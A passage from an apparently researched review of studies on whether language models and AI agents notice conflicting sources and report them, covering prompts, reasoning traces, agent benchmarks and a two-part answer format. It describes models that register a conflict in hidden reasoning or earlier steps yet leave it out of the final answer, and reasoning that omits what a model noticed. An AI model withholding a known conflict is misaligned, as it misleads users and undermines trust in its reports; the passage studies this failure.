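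Many of the newly reported conflicts probably came from responses that already contained both answers and needed only to state that they conflicted. When a response gives only one of two answers, adding the other raises its answer recall by 50 points. If all the newly reported conflicts had come from adding missing answers, average answer recall would have risen by about 8 points, but it rose by about 3. This estimate is rough because the instruction may also have caused some responses to drop answers.

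The instruction helped least on questions with both conflicting and compatible answers, where average conflict recall rose from 46.0 to 53.3, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals. Recall rose from 53.1 to 72.9 on open questions where all the answers conflicted, and from 54.5 to 71.3 on yes/no questions. When only some answers conflict, the model has to work out which ones, and a general reminder that some might conflict doesn't identify them.

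When Nachshoni and colleagues tested four models on questions with only compatible answers, the conflict-aware prompt lowered answer F1 by up to 5.5 points. A developer who adds the instruction to every prompt may therefore make some ordinary answers worse. Answer F1 doesn't measure how often the models invented conflicts.

Other instructions have had uneven effects. Naming the type of conflict raised scores on conflicting opinions in CONFLICTS, but Liu and colleagues found that asking for all perspectives barely changed the ConflictScore of models' reports. Instructions alone may not be enough, though training on CSEG's grades improved citations much more clearly than it improved conflict reporting.

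### Conflicts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Several studies from late 2026 looked for signs that a model had detected a conflict before it answered. Luo and colleagues chose questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models they tested could usually answer correctly without help. They gave the models a document supporting a wrong answer and asked them to choose an answer and briefly justify it. They ran the same test on two existing datasets. The conflict was between a document and what the model had learned in training, rather than between two documents.

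Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two openly available models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can notice a conflict and fail to report it. Many chat interfaces hide the reasoning by default, so a user would not see those mentions.

Claude showed the opposite pattern, mentioning the conflict far more often in its justification than in its reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record, and a model may have registered a conflict that its reasoning doesn't mention. Luo and colleagues use the term "silent adoption" for cases in which a model follows the false document without mentioning a conflict. They interpret this as a failure to register the conflict, but the lack of a mention doesn't establish that.

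In a second experiment, the models had to use the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which contain the kind of errors users are most likely to need help with. The models could usually answer the question correctly without the document, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the drop. A convincing document may have kept them from recalling the right answer, or led them to accept the false one.

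### Agents that find a problem and leave it out

An agent that runs many searches has more opportunities to lose track of a conflict between finding it and writing the answer. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, measured these stages separately. They chose tasks on which the underlying model had confidently given a wrong answer before searching, along with control tasks on which it had been right or unsure. A model judge then scored two behaviours:

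- "Identify" measures whether the agent's earlier steps named a specific disagreement, a mistaken prior belief or a missing fact. The score is an F1 that compares the conflict tasks with the controls.
- "Escalate" is the share of wrong final answers that told the user about a specific disagreement or alternative. A general "please verify" doesn't count.

Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90.0 on Identify and 0.0 on Escalate for BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. An F1 of 90.0 requires a recall of at least 82%, so the agent must have identified a problem in at least 95 of the 116 conflict tasks. It answered about 52 of the 116 incorrectly, so it must have identified a problem in at least 31 of the tasks it got wrong. None of its answers mentioned a problem.

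This is strong evidence of a failure to report, though it depends on the judge's accuracy. Sun and colleagues had three people label 50 deliberately difficult cases for each measure, and the judge agreed with the majority in 70% of cases for Identify and 72% for Escalate. In some cases, the problem the agent identified could also have been a missing fact rather than a conflict. In others, the agent may have concluded that it had resolved the problem before it answered.

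The agents were then given a prompt that asked them to name conflicts and state any remaining uncertainty. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require evidence from many documents, Escalate rose from 1.6 to 60.7 for an agent running on GPT-5 and from 13.9 to 60.8 for Claude Code. The prompt's effect on disclosure evidently depends on the task, since Claude Code's score on BrowseComp rose only from 0.0 to 3.9.

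GPT-5's accuracy on MoNaCo fell from 30.1% to 23.2% on the conflict tasks and from 50.2% to 37.3% on the controls. Escalate covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the prompt also made agents express needless doubt about correct ones. GPT-5's Identify score stayed very low, at 3.7, even though most of its wrong answers now disclosed a specific uncertainty. As with Claude's reasoning, the agent may have noticed a conflict even if it doesn't appear in the earlier steps.

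Sometimes the response format gives a model no place to report a conflict. In Pandey's tests of conflicting instructions, agents that acted by calling a tool almost never wrote any text. But of the 506 runs that did include text, 70% named neither the contradiction nor the instruction that the agent had overridden, so the format only partly explains why agents don't report conflicts. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found that five small and mid-sized models, given two opposing roles in one prompt, mentioned the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly but left it out of half of their responses during tasks.

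### What the comparisons cannot separate

Asking a model directly whether its sources contradict each other, or warning it in the prompt that they might, makes it compare them. If it then finds a conflict, that can rule out inability as the explanation for a particular error. But the model may not have compared the sources when it answered the original question, so the result doesn't show whether it noticed the conflict then and left it out.

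Hou and colleagues used the same 48 questions for ordinary answers, direct requests to find contradictions, and conflict-free versions, but they published only totals. Results for each question would show how often a model gave a one-sided answer even though it could identify the conflict and recognise the revised passages as consistent. Those cases would rule out both an inability to detect the conflict and a general readiness to say "conflict", but they wouldn't show whether the model had compared the passages when it gave the one-sided answer.

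A model's internal activity may provide better evidence. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) studied a very small Qwen model that had read two conflicting documents. They found that which document the model followed and whether it disclosed the conflict corresponded to separate patterns of activity. When they strengthened the patterns linked to disclosure, the model reported the conflict in some cases where it had given a one-sided response.

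If larger models work the same way, choosing an answer and reporting a conflict could need separate remedies. But this intervention worked only partly, and only in the one small model. It also doesn't prove that the model had detected a conflict without reporting it, because strengthening those patterns could just make the model more likely to write about conflicts.

### Giving each source its own place in the answer

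Developers can change the format of a model's answers without knowing why it left out a conflict. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) propose a two-part format: "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." Before answering, the model writes down which of the supplied facts its own knowledge confirms or contradicts.

The notes seem to help models use knowledge they would otherwise ignore. The researchers took questions that two models could answer correctly on their own, then supplied facts that pointed to a wrong answer. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. With the notes, these figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%. In a sample of 225 questions, including some it couldn't answer on its own, Qwen marked the false fact as wrong in its notes 78.4% of the time.

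The notes can also report conflicts that don't exist, since the model may "correct" a true fact. Pham and Tran therefore trained a small model to estimate how reliable each note was and to word it accordingly. Wording all of Qwen's notes confidently would have made 20% to 25% of them confident falsehoods. The estimates reduced this share to 2% to 3%.

When a task requires a single answer, another component of the system chooses one or abstains. The system's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the researchers' own benchmark, it scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative method. On questions about housing law, where the model's own knowledge was poor, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. These scores measure the final choice, not whether the two-part answer helped a reader understand the conflict.

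A developer could use a similar format for two documents, with a sentence for each: "One source gives 20 million deaths. The other gives 50 million." That would make omission much harder, but the response could still imply that both totals were right. Pham and Tran's format also has the model label the two answers as agreeing, complementary or conflicting. A model that can't tell whether two answers conflict could mislabel them, but the reader could still compare both.
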